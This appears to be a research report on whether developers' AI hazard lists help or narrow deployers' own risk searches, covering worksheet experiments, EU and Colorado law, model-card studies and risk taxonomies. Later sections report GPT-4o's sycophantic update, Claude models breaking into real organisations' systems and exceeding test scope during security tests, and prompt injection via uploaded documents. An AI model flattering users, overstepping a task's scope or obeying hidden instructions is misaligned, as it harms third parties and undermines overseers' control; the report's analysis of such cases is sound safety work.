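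People in the chatbot teams with AI also felt more confident about assessing risks, less anxious, and more comfortable recommending the chatbot to a friend, even though they had just listed more risks than the other teams. They may have felt that they now knew how to reduce those risks. But the medical students with an incomplete list were also more confident without being more accurate, so a deployer shouldn't take its staff's confidence to mean that they have found everything.

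### Guide words and prefilled worksheets

Two hospitals could both say they had done a HAZOP after doing very different work. At the first, staff see the step "pass urgent messages to a nurse" with the guide word "no", and have to work out how a message could fail to arrive. At the second, the worksheet already lists "message not delivered", with "software fault" as the cause and "automatic alert" as the safeguard. Staff there could agree with the whole entry without mentioning another cause, such as the nurse line closing at ten.

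No experiment appears to have compared these two ways of working on the same system. The closest evidence comes from a different task. In *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives* (Bond, Carlson and Keeney, 2010), business students listed everything that would matter to them in choosing an MBA course. Some received a blank page, and others received a page with five headings: professional benefits, professional costs, personal benefits, personal costs and other. A third group received a page with examples, such as "school reputation", already written on the first four lines.

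| Page | Objectives on the finished page | Of these, supplied by the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Blank | 9.2 | 0 |
| Headings | 12.7 | 0 |
| Four examples | 12.2 | 4 |

The headings helped considerably. The total overstates how much the examples helped, because students with a blank page thought of about 2.2 of the four examples anyway. After adjusting for this, Bond and colleagues estimated the examples group's total at 10.45, which was significantly below the headings group's and not significantly different from the blank-page group's.

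The examples don't seem to have reduced what students found beyond them. Students with a blank page listed about seven objectives that weren't among the examples (9.2 − 2.2), while students who saw the examples listed 8.2. This rough comparison is some evidence against the idea that any list of specific items narrows a search. However, four examples at the top of a page are much less than a complete worksheet, and three of them were about reputation or ranking, so students could easily see that they didn't cover everything.

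Headings probably work by moving people on from whatever they thought of first. Bond and colleagues reanalysed earlier data and found that people concentrated on a few kinds of objective. In one study, participants listed 2.6 objectives from their best-covered category and 0.6 from their worst. If they had spread their attention evenly, the figures would have been about 1.8 and 1.4.

This advantage depends on the headings covering the whole problem. Nearly any reason for choosing a course is either personal or professional, and either a cost or a benefit. HAZOP guide words are similarly broad, because they describe ways any intention can fail, whether or not those failures have happened before. Many AI risk taxonomies instead use topics such as privacy, bias and misuse. A message that goes to the billing office doesn't clearly belong under any of these, so a hospital could search each topic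 thoroughly and still miss it.

People also need some direction from an open prompt. In the chatbot workshops, Govers and colleagues found that two structured methods had a clear advantage over a blank canvas, though neither supplied any risks. In one, teams traced the consequences of the system becoming mainstream, and then the consequences of those consequences. In the other, they imagined what a particular person would see, hear, think and feel.

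Language models have made prefilled worksheets easier to produce. *SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine frontier models on 3,000 hazard analyses from the car industry. The models often described hazards plausibly, but one of their main failures was omitting context critical to the scenario. These omissions are hard to notice because each row looks complete. Siddique gives prefilled HAZOP tables as an example of the arrangement most likely to narrow engineers' thinking, though this prediction comes from theory rather than a test.

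### What makes the difference

An aid's effect on a search seems to depend on how specific it is, when people see it, how much authority it has, and how complete it looks. The evidence is much better for some of these properties than for others.

Specific entries save people from having to think of those hazards, but help them less than headings do in finding others. In the MBA experiment, participants listed more objectives when given headings than when given examples. Similarly, memory research finds that category names usually improve people's recall of a list, while showing them some of its items often impairs their recall of the rest. But a single unusual example may be more useful than a heading. Staff who read that a patient used the chatbot to write a goodbye letter to her family may think of hazards that the heading "emotional harm" would not have suggested.

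The best evidence on timing comes from Wallner and Bäuml. In their first experiment, 144 students studied 24 words and then had two minutes to recall 12 of them. One group saw the other 12 words at the start, a second never saw them, and a third could bring them up at any time by pressing a button.

| When students saw the other 12 words | Recall in first experiment | Recall in second experiment |
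|---|---|---|
| At the start | 37% | 42% |
| Never | 49% | 52% |
| When they chose | 47% | 52% |

Students who could choose when to see the words waited 50 seconds on average. By then they had probably remembered most of what they were going to, so seeing the words could no longer reduce their recall much. They recalled no more than the group that never saw the words.

The participants in Govers and colleagues' workshops preferred a similar order. An early version of the AI tool offered ideas every five to seven minutes without being asked, and people found it intrusive and patronising. With the final version, one participant said that nobody in the team wanted to use it until they had come up with their own ideas. The researchers didn't compare early and late use on the same task, so it's unclear whether waiting helped people find more risks.

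Authority is the least certain of the four. Siddique's account of self-doubt relies on it, and it seems reasonable that a nurse would defer more to the company that built the model than to a colleague's notes. But Russo and Kolzow found no such effect of credibility in their fault-tree experiments. Researchers could easily test this directly by giving two groups of hospital staff the same incomplete list, telling one group that the developer wrote it and the other that a trainee did, and counting the unlisted hazards each group found.

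A list that looks complete gives people little reason to keep looking, but warning them that it isn't complete has had mixed results. A warning made little difference to the students in the car experiment. In their third experiment, Bond and colleagues waited until people had finished their lists, then told them that important objectives were missing and challenged them to add more. People did add more, and the quality of their objectives didn't fall.

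The difference may be that the students judging car failures only had to give a number, whereas Bond and colleagues' participants had to write something down. A request for more hazards can also set the number too high. Fleming and England warn that if people read that experts find an implausibly large number of hazards, an honest risk assessment may look incomplete and lose their trust.

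## What do frontier developers tell deployers about risk, and what must deployers do with it?

In most of the experiments, researchers wrote the list and knew what it left out. Deployers of a frontier model get their information from several documents written for different purposes, and as of December 2026 the law requires them to add very little analysis of their own. The European Union has postponed its strictest duties on deployers, and Colorado repealed its own before they took effect.

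### System cards, usage policies and guides for builders

Developers write system cards largely to explain why a model is safe enough to release. In the second half of 2025, Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.5, OpenAI's for GPT-5 and Google's documents for Gemini 3 Pro all covered dangerous capabilities such as help with biological weapons and cyberattacks. Anthropic also reported whether its model deceived people and how often hidden instructions in a document or web page could hijack it. OpenAI had sections on invented facts, flattery and answers to health questions. Google published a short model card and covered the most dangerous capabilities in a separate report. These documents show the kind of list a deployer starts from, though newer models have since replaced all three.

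A hospital can use some of this material. The results on health questions would help it judge the risk of wrong advice, and the results on hidden instructions would matter if its chatbot read documents that patients upload. But the hospital can do little about whether the model could help someone make a weapon.

Usage policies address deployers directly. Anthropic's policy of September 2025 counted healthcare among its high-risk uses. For services offered to the public, it required businesses to have a qualified professional review the model's advice before it went out and to disclose that they were using AI. OpenAI's policy of October 2025 prohibited tailored medical advice without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional. These rules require a safeguard, but they don't require deployers to consider what else could go wrong. The hospital could assign a nurse to review the chatbot's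 answers without considering who would review them after ten at night.

Developers also publish technical guides for people who build on their models. In 2025, OpenAI's safety guide for builders recommended testing an application with a wide range of inputs, including deliberate attempts to break it. Of these documents, this guide comes closest to an instruction to search for hazards. However, testers who type messages to a chatbot mostly find hazards that appear in its replies. If the chatbot correctly refers someone to a nurse but the nurse has gone home, they could easily miss the problem.

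*Developing a Risk Identification Framework for Foundation Model Uses* (Piorkowski, Richards and colleagues, 2025) points out that organisations often license a model instead of building one, and often get no details of how the developer assessed its risks. They may have only the developer's documentation and public test results to go on.

### High-risk systems under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, calls the organisation that supplies an AI system its provider. A hospital that buys a finished chatbot is only its deployer, but one that builds a chatbot on someone else's model and runs it under its own name is both its provider and its deployer.

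The Act puts its heaviest duties on high-risk systems. Annex III lists the high-risk uses, which include triaging emergency patients. A chatbot that decides who needs urgent care may well qualify, while one that only gives out visiting hours does not. AI in products that need independent safety approval, such as some medical devices, can also be high-risk.

These duties have not started. The European Union postponed them through an amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), dated 8 July 2026. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law entered into force on 27 July and also simplified documentation for smaller companies. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The EU delayed the duties partly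 because European standards bodies had missed two deadlines for the technical standards that companies were supposed to follow. By October 2026 those bodies had published only one standard, on quality management.

Under the Act as adopted in 2024, the provider has most of the responsibility for looking for risks. It must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights from both intended use and foreseeable misuse. Article 13 requires the provider's instructions for use to include the circumstances that could lead to these risks, along with the system's purpose, its accuracy and the human oversight it needs.

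Article 26 then requires deployers to follow those instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, and base their monitoring on the same instructions. If they have reason to think using the system as instructed is dangerous, they must inform the provider and the authorities and stop using it. This requires deployers to respond to unlisted hazards they become aware of, but not to look for them.

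Article 27 also requires some deployers to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use a system. This applies to public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and deployers that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. It covers most of the uses in Annex III, but not systems that are high-risk only because they are part of a regulated product. The deployer must describe how and how often it will use the system, who is likely to be affected, what specific harms those people could suffer, how staff will oversee the system, and what it will do if something goes wrong.

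This is the Act's clearest requirement that deployers look for risks themselves. A hospital that had to name the affected groups might think of patients who don't read well, or parents writing on behalf of a child, and then ask what could happen to them. These required topics work more like the headings that helped business students list their objectives than like a closed list of risks.

The same article can reduce the deployer's work in two ways. The deployer must take the provider's instructions into account when it identifies harms, and "in similar cases" it may rely on an earlier assessment, including one by the provider. The Act doesn't define "similar". Two hospitals might use the same triage chatbot for the same purpose, but if only one has a nurse on duty all night, an assessment written for that hospital would miss the hours when patients at the other are most at risk.

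Article 27 also requires the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI, to produce a template questionnaire for these assessments. Deployers will have to send the completed template to a national authority. The range of harms they look for may depend on whether the template uses open questions or tick-boxes for common harms.

European data protection law already requires many organisations to assess the risks of processing sensitive personal data on a large scale. A hospital chatbot that stores patients' symptoms would probably need such an assessment. Once the high-risk rules apply, deployers will have to use the provider's instructions when they prepare the assessment.

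### What developers must disclose about general-purpose models

The AI Act's separate rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. Article 53 requires developers to tell companies that want to build a model into their own systems enough about its capabilities and limitations for those companies to meet their legal obligations.

Annex XII requires the developer to describe at least the model's intended tasks, its acceptable use policy, its technical requirements, and the kinds of data used to train it. It doesn't require a list of risks, although a developer would find it hard to explain a model's limitations without mentioning some. The information goes to the company that builds the system, so a hospital that buys a finished chatbot depends on what the seller chooses to pass on, at least until the rules for high-risk systems begin to apply.

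The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. According to the European Parliament's timeline, the Commission treats the code as comparable to an official standard, but only an official standard would give developers a legal presumption of compliance.

The Code's safety chapter, which covers the most capable models, combines a fixed list with an open search. Every developer that signs it must assess four risks:

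- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- loss of human control over the model;
- cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation of people.

Developers must also look for other systemic risks, which come from the most advanced capabilities and could cause harm on a very large scale. They start from broad categories such as public health, public security and fundamental rights, then consider what the model can do, how it tends to behave and what is known about similar models. From this they list possible risks, decide which are systemic, and write scenarios showing how each systemic risk could lead to harm.

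A developer therefore can't comply by checking only the four entries on the fixed list. But its staff know those four before they look for others, which could steer their search. The Code doesn't require anyone to search without having seen the list.

The developer's results will be of limited use to the hospital, because a problem like a nurse line that closes at ten will never be a systemic risk. Developers also send their full reports to the AI Office. They only have to publish summaries, and only when these help to assess or reduce systemic risks. The Code doesn't require deployers to use the results or add to them.

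### Colorado's law before and after its repeal

Colorado's first AI law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), covered AI systems that make or strongly influence important decisions about people, such as whether they get a job, a loan or medical care. It required developers to give deployers the information they needed for their own impact assessments, "through artifacts such as model cards, dataset cards, or other impact assessments".

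Deployers then had to complete the assessment, repeat it at least once a year, and do another within 90 days of any substantial modification. They could hire someone else to do it, and one assessment could cover several comparable systems. Each assessment had to analyse whether the particular deployment posed any "known or reasonably foreseeable" risk of algorithmic discrimination, which means unlawful unequal treatment on grounds such as race, age or disability. Since this included risks the deployer could reasonably foresee, copying the developer's known risks might not have been enough.

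However, deployers had to look only for discrimination. If the hospital's chatbot had given every patient the same dangerous advice about chest pain, it would have harmed people without discriminating against anyone, so deployers would not have had to look for that harm.

The law also required deployers to have a risk management programme, and named two recognised frameworks for judging it. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, had already warned that people confuse such frameworks with risk assessments. A framework helps an organisation manage its risks in general, while an assessment identifies and evaluates the risks of a particular system. The hospital could have had a well-organised programme, with named managers and annual reviews, and still overlooked the night-time nurse line.

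Deployers with fewer than 50 full-time employees could skip both the programme and the assessment if they kept to the developer's stated uses and didn't train the system on their own data. They also had to give consumers any comparable impact assessment that the developer had supplied. They still owed consumers reasonable care, but many would probably have relied entirely on the developer's analysis.

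The law included a useful way to expand hazard lists. If a deployer credibly reported that a system had discriminated, the law would have required the developer to disclose the risk within 90 days to the state's attorney general and to every other deployer it knew of.

None of this took effect. On 14 May 2026 the governor signed a replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026). The law firm Davis Polk notes that the new law omits the impact assessments, risk management programmes and duty of reasonable care.

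Developers must still give deployers a list that includes the system's intended uses, known harmful uses, "known limitations" and "known risks", and the circumstances in which nobody should use it. They must also explain how to monitor the system and review its decisions. Lowenstein Sandler, another law firm, notes that the 90-day warning is gone, but developers have to tell deployers about important updates and changes to the system's limitations.

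The old law required developers to disclose risks that were "known or reasonably foreseeable", and the new one mentions only known risks. Developers therefore have less reason to look for risks, since they don't have to disclose the ones they don't know about. But the new list isn't restricted to discrimination, so it could include kinds of hazard that the old one would have left out.

Deployers no longer have to search for hazards. They must tell people when they use the technology for an important decision, explain decisions that go against someone, and offer a human review where this is commercially reasonable. The reviewer must understand the system's main limitations and must not simply accept its output. A review may catch a bad decision about one person, but only after the system is in use.

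Liability gives deployers some reason to look beyond the developer's list of hazards. In a discrimination case, the law divides liability between developer and deployer according to fault. A developer isn't liable under these provisions for a use it never intended, documented or marketed, and contracts generally can't make one side pay for the other's discrimination. An employer that uses a general writing assistant to rank job applicants therefore can't expect to pass the blame to the assistant's developer. Again, this incentive applies only to discrimination.

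Most of the new law won't apply to the hospital's chatbot, because the law largely exempts healthcare providers in Colorado that are subject to federal health privacy law. The exemption doesn't cover employment decisions, so if the hospital bought software to rank applicants for nursing jobs, the supplier would have to give it a list of known risks. The company that made the underlying model might not have to, because the law excludes anyone whose component is used in such a system without their actual knowledge.

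The law also does not cover chatbots that only provide information if nobody intends them for important decisions and an acceptable use policy forbids using their output for such decisions. A usage policy can therefore help determine whether a deployer is entitled to a hazard list.

The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. In May, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned that a lawsuit by the AI company xAI could delay it, but Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* (2026) still gave the same date on 20 November. Davis Polk says the law can start only if the attorney general finishes the accompanying rules by then, but the law's effective-date clause contains no such condition.

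The Colorado Attorney General's office filed draft rules on 11 August and accepted comments until at least 26 October, according to its *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*. Crenshaw (2026) asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce. The revised draft kept the January date, and the office offered only to focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations".

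Another Colorado law, on chatbots, starts the same day. According to the attorney general's summary, operators must estimate users' ages, disclose that users are talking to an AI, protect teenagers from sexual content and emotional dependence, and have a procedure for users who mention suicide or self-harm. The law also bars anyone from presenting a chatbot's output as equivalent to a licensed professional's services. These requirements are in effect a short hazard list written by the legislature. The hazards are serious, and the list would help an operator that had never thought of them. But as the summary describes the law, an operator could address every hazard on the list without asking what else might go wrong in its own service.

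The table compares the rules on who must look for hazards and what a deployer may do with the developer's work.

| Rule and its status in December 2026 | Who must identify hazards? | May the deployer reuse the developer's analysis? | Must the deployer search beyond it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems in general (starts December 2027 or August 2028) | The system's provider | Yes, and it must follow the provider's instructions | No, but it must act on dangers it becomes aware of |
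| EU AI Act, fundamental rights impact assessment (starts December 2027) | Public bodies, providers of public services, and some lenders and insurers | Yes, in similar cases | Yes, for the people its own use affects, unless it can rely on an earlier assessment |
| EU AI Act, information about general-purpose models (in force) | No one under this rule; the developer documents the model | Yes | No |
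| Code of Practice (in use, voluntary) | The developer, for systemic risks only | Not addressed | No |
| Colorado's 2024 law (repealed before it took effect) | Developer and deployer, for discrimination only | Yes, as material for its own assessment | Yes, for foreseeable discrimination; small deployers could skip the assessment |
| Colorado's 2026 law (starts 1 January 2027) | No one expressly; the developer discloses what it knows | Yes | No, though it can be liable for discrimination |

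### The case for supplying a list

Withholding a hazard list could be worse than providing one, even if the list narrows some deployers' searches. Deployers can't discover some things about a model themselves, or can do so only at great expense. For example, the developer may know from millions of conversations that its model gradually starts to agree with users who keep insisting on something. A hospital deploying the model would need many long test conversations to discover this, and might first learn of it from a patient who had talked the chatbot into approving a double dose.

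Piorkowski and colleagues at IBM make this argument in more detail. They divide an AI application into six parts, each with its own risks: the general field (such as hiring), the specific use, the context, the training data, the model, and the prompt (the instructions and other input the model receives). They want the people who know each part best to identify its risks while that knowledge is still available. For the model and its original training data, those people work for the developer. Developers rarely disclose the training data, so outsiders can look for problems in it only indirectly, by examining large numbers of the model's answers.

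Dividing the work this way also saves effort. If the hospital later uses the same model to draft discharge letters, the model's tendency to invent facts is already known, so the hospital only has to assess the new use and its context. Piorkowski and colleagues propose this design with a worked example, but they haven't measured how much time it saves or whether it helps anyone find more risks.

They also argue that deployers need lists to learn about the risks. The field changes so quickly that no one in an organisation is likely to know every risk, so they consider teaching users about the risks as important as identifying them. A dentist with eight staff may never have heard that text hidden in an uploaded document can take control of a chatbot, and she couldn't discover this by thinking carefully about her surgery.

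Small deployers like her have the least to lose from a list. It can at most reduce *p*, her chance of finding an unlisted hazard, to zero, and *p* is already close to zero if she would hardly have searched anyway. Suppose 40 hazards are relevant to her chatbot and half of them are on the list. If she would find 5% of the 40 unaided, she would find two, probably one on the list and one not. If she instead reads the list, recognises 80% of its entries as relevant and stops looking, she finds 16 hazards but misses the unlisted one. The hospital in the first table missed four that it would otherwise have found, because its staff were already good at finding unlisted hazards.

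This supports giving small deployers a list, but it doesn't justify excusing them from all further analysis, as Colorado's 2024 law nearly did. The dentist's *p* may be low because she has never had a reason to look. She knows things the developer doesn't, such as that her receptionist leaves at noon on Fridays and that many of her patients take blood thinners.

Khlaaf objects to general lists mainly because they don't show how a harm would arise in a particular setting, how likely it would be there, or how to find it. In her view, nobody can properly assess a general-purpose model's safety without first defining where and how people will use it.

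Like Leveson and Thomas, she distinguishes safety from doing what the designers intended. If tests showed that a model reliably follows instructions, the hospital still would not know whether its own instructions are safe.

The two papers agree that the use determines which risks matter, but they start differently. Piorkowski and colleagues start with a taxonomy of risks and ask which ones apply to a given use. This works well for removing irrelevant risks, but the hospital can't add a missing risk if it only selects from the taxonomy.

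Khlaaf proposes starting with what engineers of self-driving cars call an operational design domain, a description of the specific conditions in which a system should work properly. The hospital might write that its chatbot is for adults who write in English about non-urgent problems while a nurse is on duty. It can then ask what happens when each condition doesn't hold, such as when a 15-year-old writes in Polish at two in the morning about a pain in his chest.

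## How much do AI developers' risk lists leave out?

Nobody appears to have measured how many of the hazards in a real deployment a frontier developer's list covers. However, researchers have counted the risks that thousands of smaller developers write down, and have compared published taxonomies with one another. Several recent incidents also make it possible to compare what a frontier developer had written beforehand with what went wrong.

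### Half a million model cards

Hugging Face is a website where anyone can publish an AI model, often with a page called a model card that describes what the model does and where it may fail. For *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025), Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues collected the 461,181 cards on the site in July 2024 and searched them for sections on risks, limitations, bias, misuse and similar subjects.

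| Model cards | Number | Share of all cards |
|---|---|---|
| All cards | 461,181 | 100% |
| Cards with a risk section | 64,116 | 14% |
| Cards whose risk section describes any risks | 9,668 | 2.1% |
| Different texts among those sections | 2,672 | 0.6% |

The researchers found that 96% of the risk sections were exact duplicates, mostly because developers had left the template's default text in place in 52,983 of them (83%). Those sections contained no hazard list. The 9,668 cards that did describe risks contained 2,672 different texts, so about 7,000 of them (72%) repeated wording from another card.

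Some of these developers were probably in much the same position as a deployer. Rao and colleagues suspect that many newer models are adaptations of existing ones, and that their developers reuse the original risk sections. Suppose someone adapts a general language model to summarise doctors' letters and copies the original model's risk section. That section might cover biased language, but not the risk that a summary leaves out an allergy.

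The copying may still have done no harm. Six in seven cards had no risk section, so developers who copied the text might otherwise have written nothing. The counts show that developers reuse lists, but they don't show that reuse made anyone miss a hazard.

### What developers mention and what goes wrong

Rao and colleagues used GPT-4o to extract 37,401 mentions of risk from the cards and sort them into seven categories. They did the same with 869 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a collection of news reports about harm from AI.

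| Category | Share of developers' risk mentions | Share of recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxic content | 44% | 27% |
| Failures and limitations of the AI system | 37% | 24% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 13% |
| Malicious use | 4% | 22% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 8% |
| Social, economic and environmental harm | under 2% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 2% |

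Developers' risk lists fall short most on malicious use. About two-thirds of the incidents in that category involved fraud, scams or the manipulation of particular people, such as deepfake videos used to cheat Canadian immigrants out of thousands of dollars. Rao and colleagues suggest that experts overlook misuse because it depends on unpredictable human behavior. Some entries that touched on misuse were too vague to help. One developer listed "outputs realistic faces" as a risk of a video model, without saying who might want the faces or why.

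Developers were often much more precise about the model itself. Some warned about texts longer than 128 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), and one warned about a bias towards female anime characters.

These shares don't show what proportion of hazards the developers missed, because a hazard can make up a small share of a list and still be on it. For example, if fraud is one of ten risks a developer lists, it makes up 10% of the list. That is below its share of incidents, but the developer hasn't missed it.

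The counts do, however, give a rough upper limit on how many cards mentioned each type of risk. If 4% of the 37,401 mentions concerned malicious use, there were about 1,500 such mentions. Even if each was on a different card, they appeared on only about one in six of the 9,668 cards that described any risks, so at least five in six didn't mention malicious use. At most about one card in 40 mentioned overreliance, the category closest to a patient trusting a chatbot in an emergency. Some of these omissions were reasonable, since a model that identifies birds in photographs is of little use to a fraudster.

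The comparison with incidents has other weaknesses. Most of the models on Hugging Face were language models, but the incidents also involved different systems, including a warehouse robot that ruptured a can of bear spray. News reports are also a poor record of some harms. If a man with chest pain stays at home because a chatbot reassured him, his family and journalists may never learn about the conversation. GPT-4o's classifications matched a person's for 84% of a sample of 50 risks. Errors at that rate could distort the smallest categories considerably, although a manual review of the final catalogue found fewer than 1% of risks in the wrong category.

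Few of these developers were frontier laboratories, whose system cards are far longer. The cards also predate most of today's AI agents, and developers' concerns can change quickly. Between October 2022 and July 2024, the share of catalogued risks about malicious use rose fourfold and the share about privacy and security rose sixfold.

A list also seems to depend on its author's professional background. Rao and colleagues also examined risks identified by researchers, 18% of which concerned society, the economy or the environment. Another 7% concerned overreliance and human agency, more than ten times the developers' figure. A hospital would therefore see a wider range of risks by reading both kinds of list than by reading only the developer's, though researchers also gave misinformation less attention than its share of incidents would suggest.

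### How much one taxonomy covers

The risks the researchers used came from the MIT AI Risk Repository, a database of risks taken from published frameworks and taxonomies. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) sorts these risks into 24 subdomains, such as fraud, environmental harm and lack of robustness, and counts how many each framework mentions. In the latest version of the paper, which covers 74 frameworks and 1,725 risks, the average framework mentions eight of the 24 subdomains, with a range from one to 20.

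The average has hardly changed as the collection has grown. MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy reported 34% for the first version. According to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025), that version had 43 frameworks in August 2024, and three updates had added 31 more by December 2025. Newer frameworks therefore seem to be about as narrow as the older ones.

Reading a second framework considerably increases the number of subdomains covered. An earlier version of the paper gives the percentage of 65 frameworks that mention each subdomain. Those percentages imply that one framework picked at random would cover eight or nine subdomains on average, while two would cover 13 or 14 between them, with three or four in common.

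However, a third of the subdomains isn't an estimate of *c*, the coverage of a list for a particular deployment. Some frameworks are deliberately narrow, such as one that deals only with catastrophic risks. A framework that mentions a single privacy risk counts as covering the whole subdomain, even if it omits the one that matters to the hospital. The 24 subdomains also come from the frameworks themselves, so a kind of risk nobody has published doesn't count as missing. And Slattery and colleagues excluded taxonomies written for a single sector, which might well be the most useful ones for a hospital.

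Still, a deployer who relies on a single framework is most likely to miss the subjects with the lowest counts. Only 32% of the 65 frameworks mentioned overreliance, a subdomain that includes using AI inappropriately in a medical emergency. Just 7% of the latest 74 mention risks from several AI systems interacting. If the hospital connected its chatbot to an insurer's AI agent, each system might wait for the other to confirm an urgent appointment, and most frameworks would give staff no reason to think of this.

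Slattery and colleagues nevertheless suggest using the 24 subdomains as a checklist when reviewing a design, and Rao and colleagues suggest that developers use taxonomies as "cheatsheets". The business students listed more objectives when they had broad headings, which gives some support to this advice. But neither team tested whether people with a taxonomy find more risks, and Slattery and colleagues say they haven't formally checked whether other people can reliably sort new risks into their categories.

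### Hazards that developers had already described

A list can fail even when it includes the relevant hazard. In three recent cases, a frontier developer had described the behavior before it caused an incident.

In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it had made the model sycophantic. The model flattered users and encouraged them in bad ideas. OpenAI had already instructed its models not to be sycophantic in its Model Spec, a public document about how they should behave. But in an account published on 2 May, OpenAI said that none of its tests before release had specifically measured sycophancy. Some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but the company released it because other test results looked good and users in a trial seemed to like it.

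In this case the hazard appeared in a document, but nobody had written a test for it. The testers were uneasy, but only the favorable results were backed by measurements. A hospital could make the same mistake if a nurse said the chatbot seemed too eager to please and the risk form had no row for that.

The case also shows that a list can go out of date overnight. A system card describes one version of a model. If the developer updates the model on a Friday, the hospital's chatbot may behave differently on Saturday, even though the hospital has changed nothing.

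The other two cases happened during security tests in 2026. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems. An outside company had built the tests. The instructions told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. The models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and continued the task.

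Separately, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. This time the testers had deliberately allowed internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the test's intended scope in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations.

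Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to a failure of operational security and two problems with the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic says it had described both problems in earlier system cards.

That is the company's own description of its record, and a general warning is easier to recognise as relevant after something has happened. Still, a reader who took the second warning seriously could have asked what the model might do if a test environment was not sealed. Neither the warning about the model nor the faulty connection in its surroundings would have caused much concern alone, so someone had to consider them together to see the risk.

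Deployers have to do the same with almost every entry on a developer's list. If the hospital lets its chatbot book appointments, "takes harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task" could mean cancelling one patient's scan to find an earlier slot for another. A staff member who reads the entry and ticks it as "noted" has not yet identified that hazard.

Anthropic also had trouble finding the incidents afterward. It first used an AI agent to search about 141,000 test transcripts in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and found three incidents. That search missed the fourth because it left out a set of transcripts that Anthropic had not realized also had internet access. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that this flagged. It found the same four incidents and no others as serious. A deployer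 that searches only for the hazards on a developer's list risks missing incidents in the same way.

### Outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is 186 pages long and covers three threats: misaligned models in high-stakes settings, AI that automates research and development, and chemical and biological weapons. A misaligned model acts against the intentions of the people who build or use it. The report concentrates on catastrophic risks, so a hospital wouldn't find an analysis of wrong medical advice in it.

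One of the eight main claims in the report's argument about misalignment is that "Threat modeling is sufficient". Threat modelling means working out how a model could cause serious harm. Because Anthropic states this claim explicitly, readers can directly challenge the completeness of its list. The report also names four limitations of its analysis, including that models may notice more often than Anthropic believes that they are being tested.

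METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, reviewed this part of the report in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was low as of July 2026. They attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and much less to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

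The reviewers were far more critical of the evidence. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. The internal version also contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one, and these made the reviewers think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

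Their agreement is therefore weak evidence that the analysis was complete. If the models were safe mostly because they weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, the same gaps could become dangerous with a more capable model. The withheld examples also show that a published list can omit hazards the developer knows about. A deployer who reads the public report can't tell how much of a gap comes from hazards the developer missed and how much from hazards it withheld.

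Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight, and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or remove passages, but the reviewers say that it removed nothing and that they didn't change their conclusions.

METR had more access for its later *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026). It again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed the threshold that Anthropic had set as an early warning.

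Anthropic's February 2026 report argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research. METR's earlier *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report didn't adequately support this. One possibility it raised was that AI could greatly speed up research well before it could do all of the work. This shows that a second reader can find gaps in an analysis even when the developer who wrote it knows far more about its own models.

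### Hazards in the model and hazards in the setting

Some hazards come from how the model behaves, and the developer can find them by testing it. Others exist only because of the deployer's users, tools or working practices, so counting every unlisted hazard as the developer's mistake would be unfair.

Many hazards depend on both the AI system and the setting where it is used. Rao and colleagues describe a scheme from earlier research with three layers: what the system can do, how people interact with it, and its effects on the wider world. A developer can test the first layer thoroughly. It can study the second with volunteers, but they won't be patients of the hospital that uses the system, and they won't be frightened or in pain.

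One way to separate the hazards is by what would remove them. The developer had a chance of finding those that a better model would remove without any change at the hospital, and the hospital had a chance of finding those that a change there would remove with the same model.

| Hazard | Would a better model remove it? | Would a change at the hospital remove it? | Who is best placed to find it? |
|---|---|---|---|
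| The chatbot invents a drug interaction | Yes | Only by keeping it away from questions about medicines | The developer |
| The chatbot approves a double dose after a patient insists for half an hour | Yes | Partly, by limiting the length of conversations | The developer, through long test conversations |
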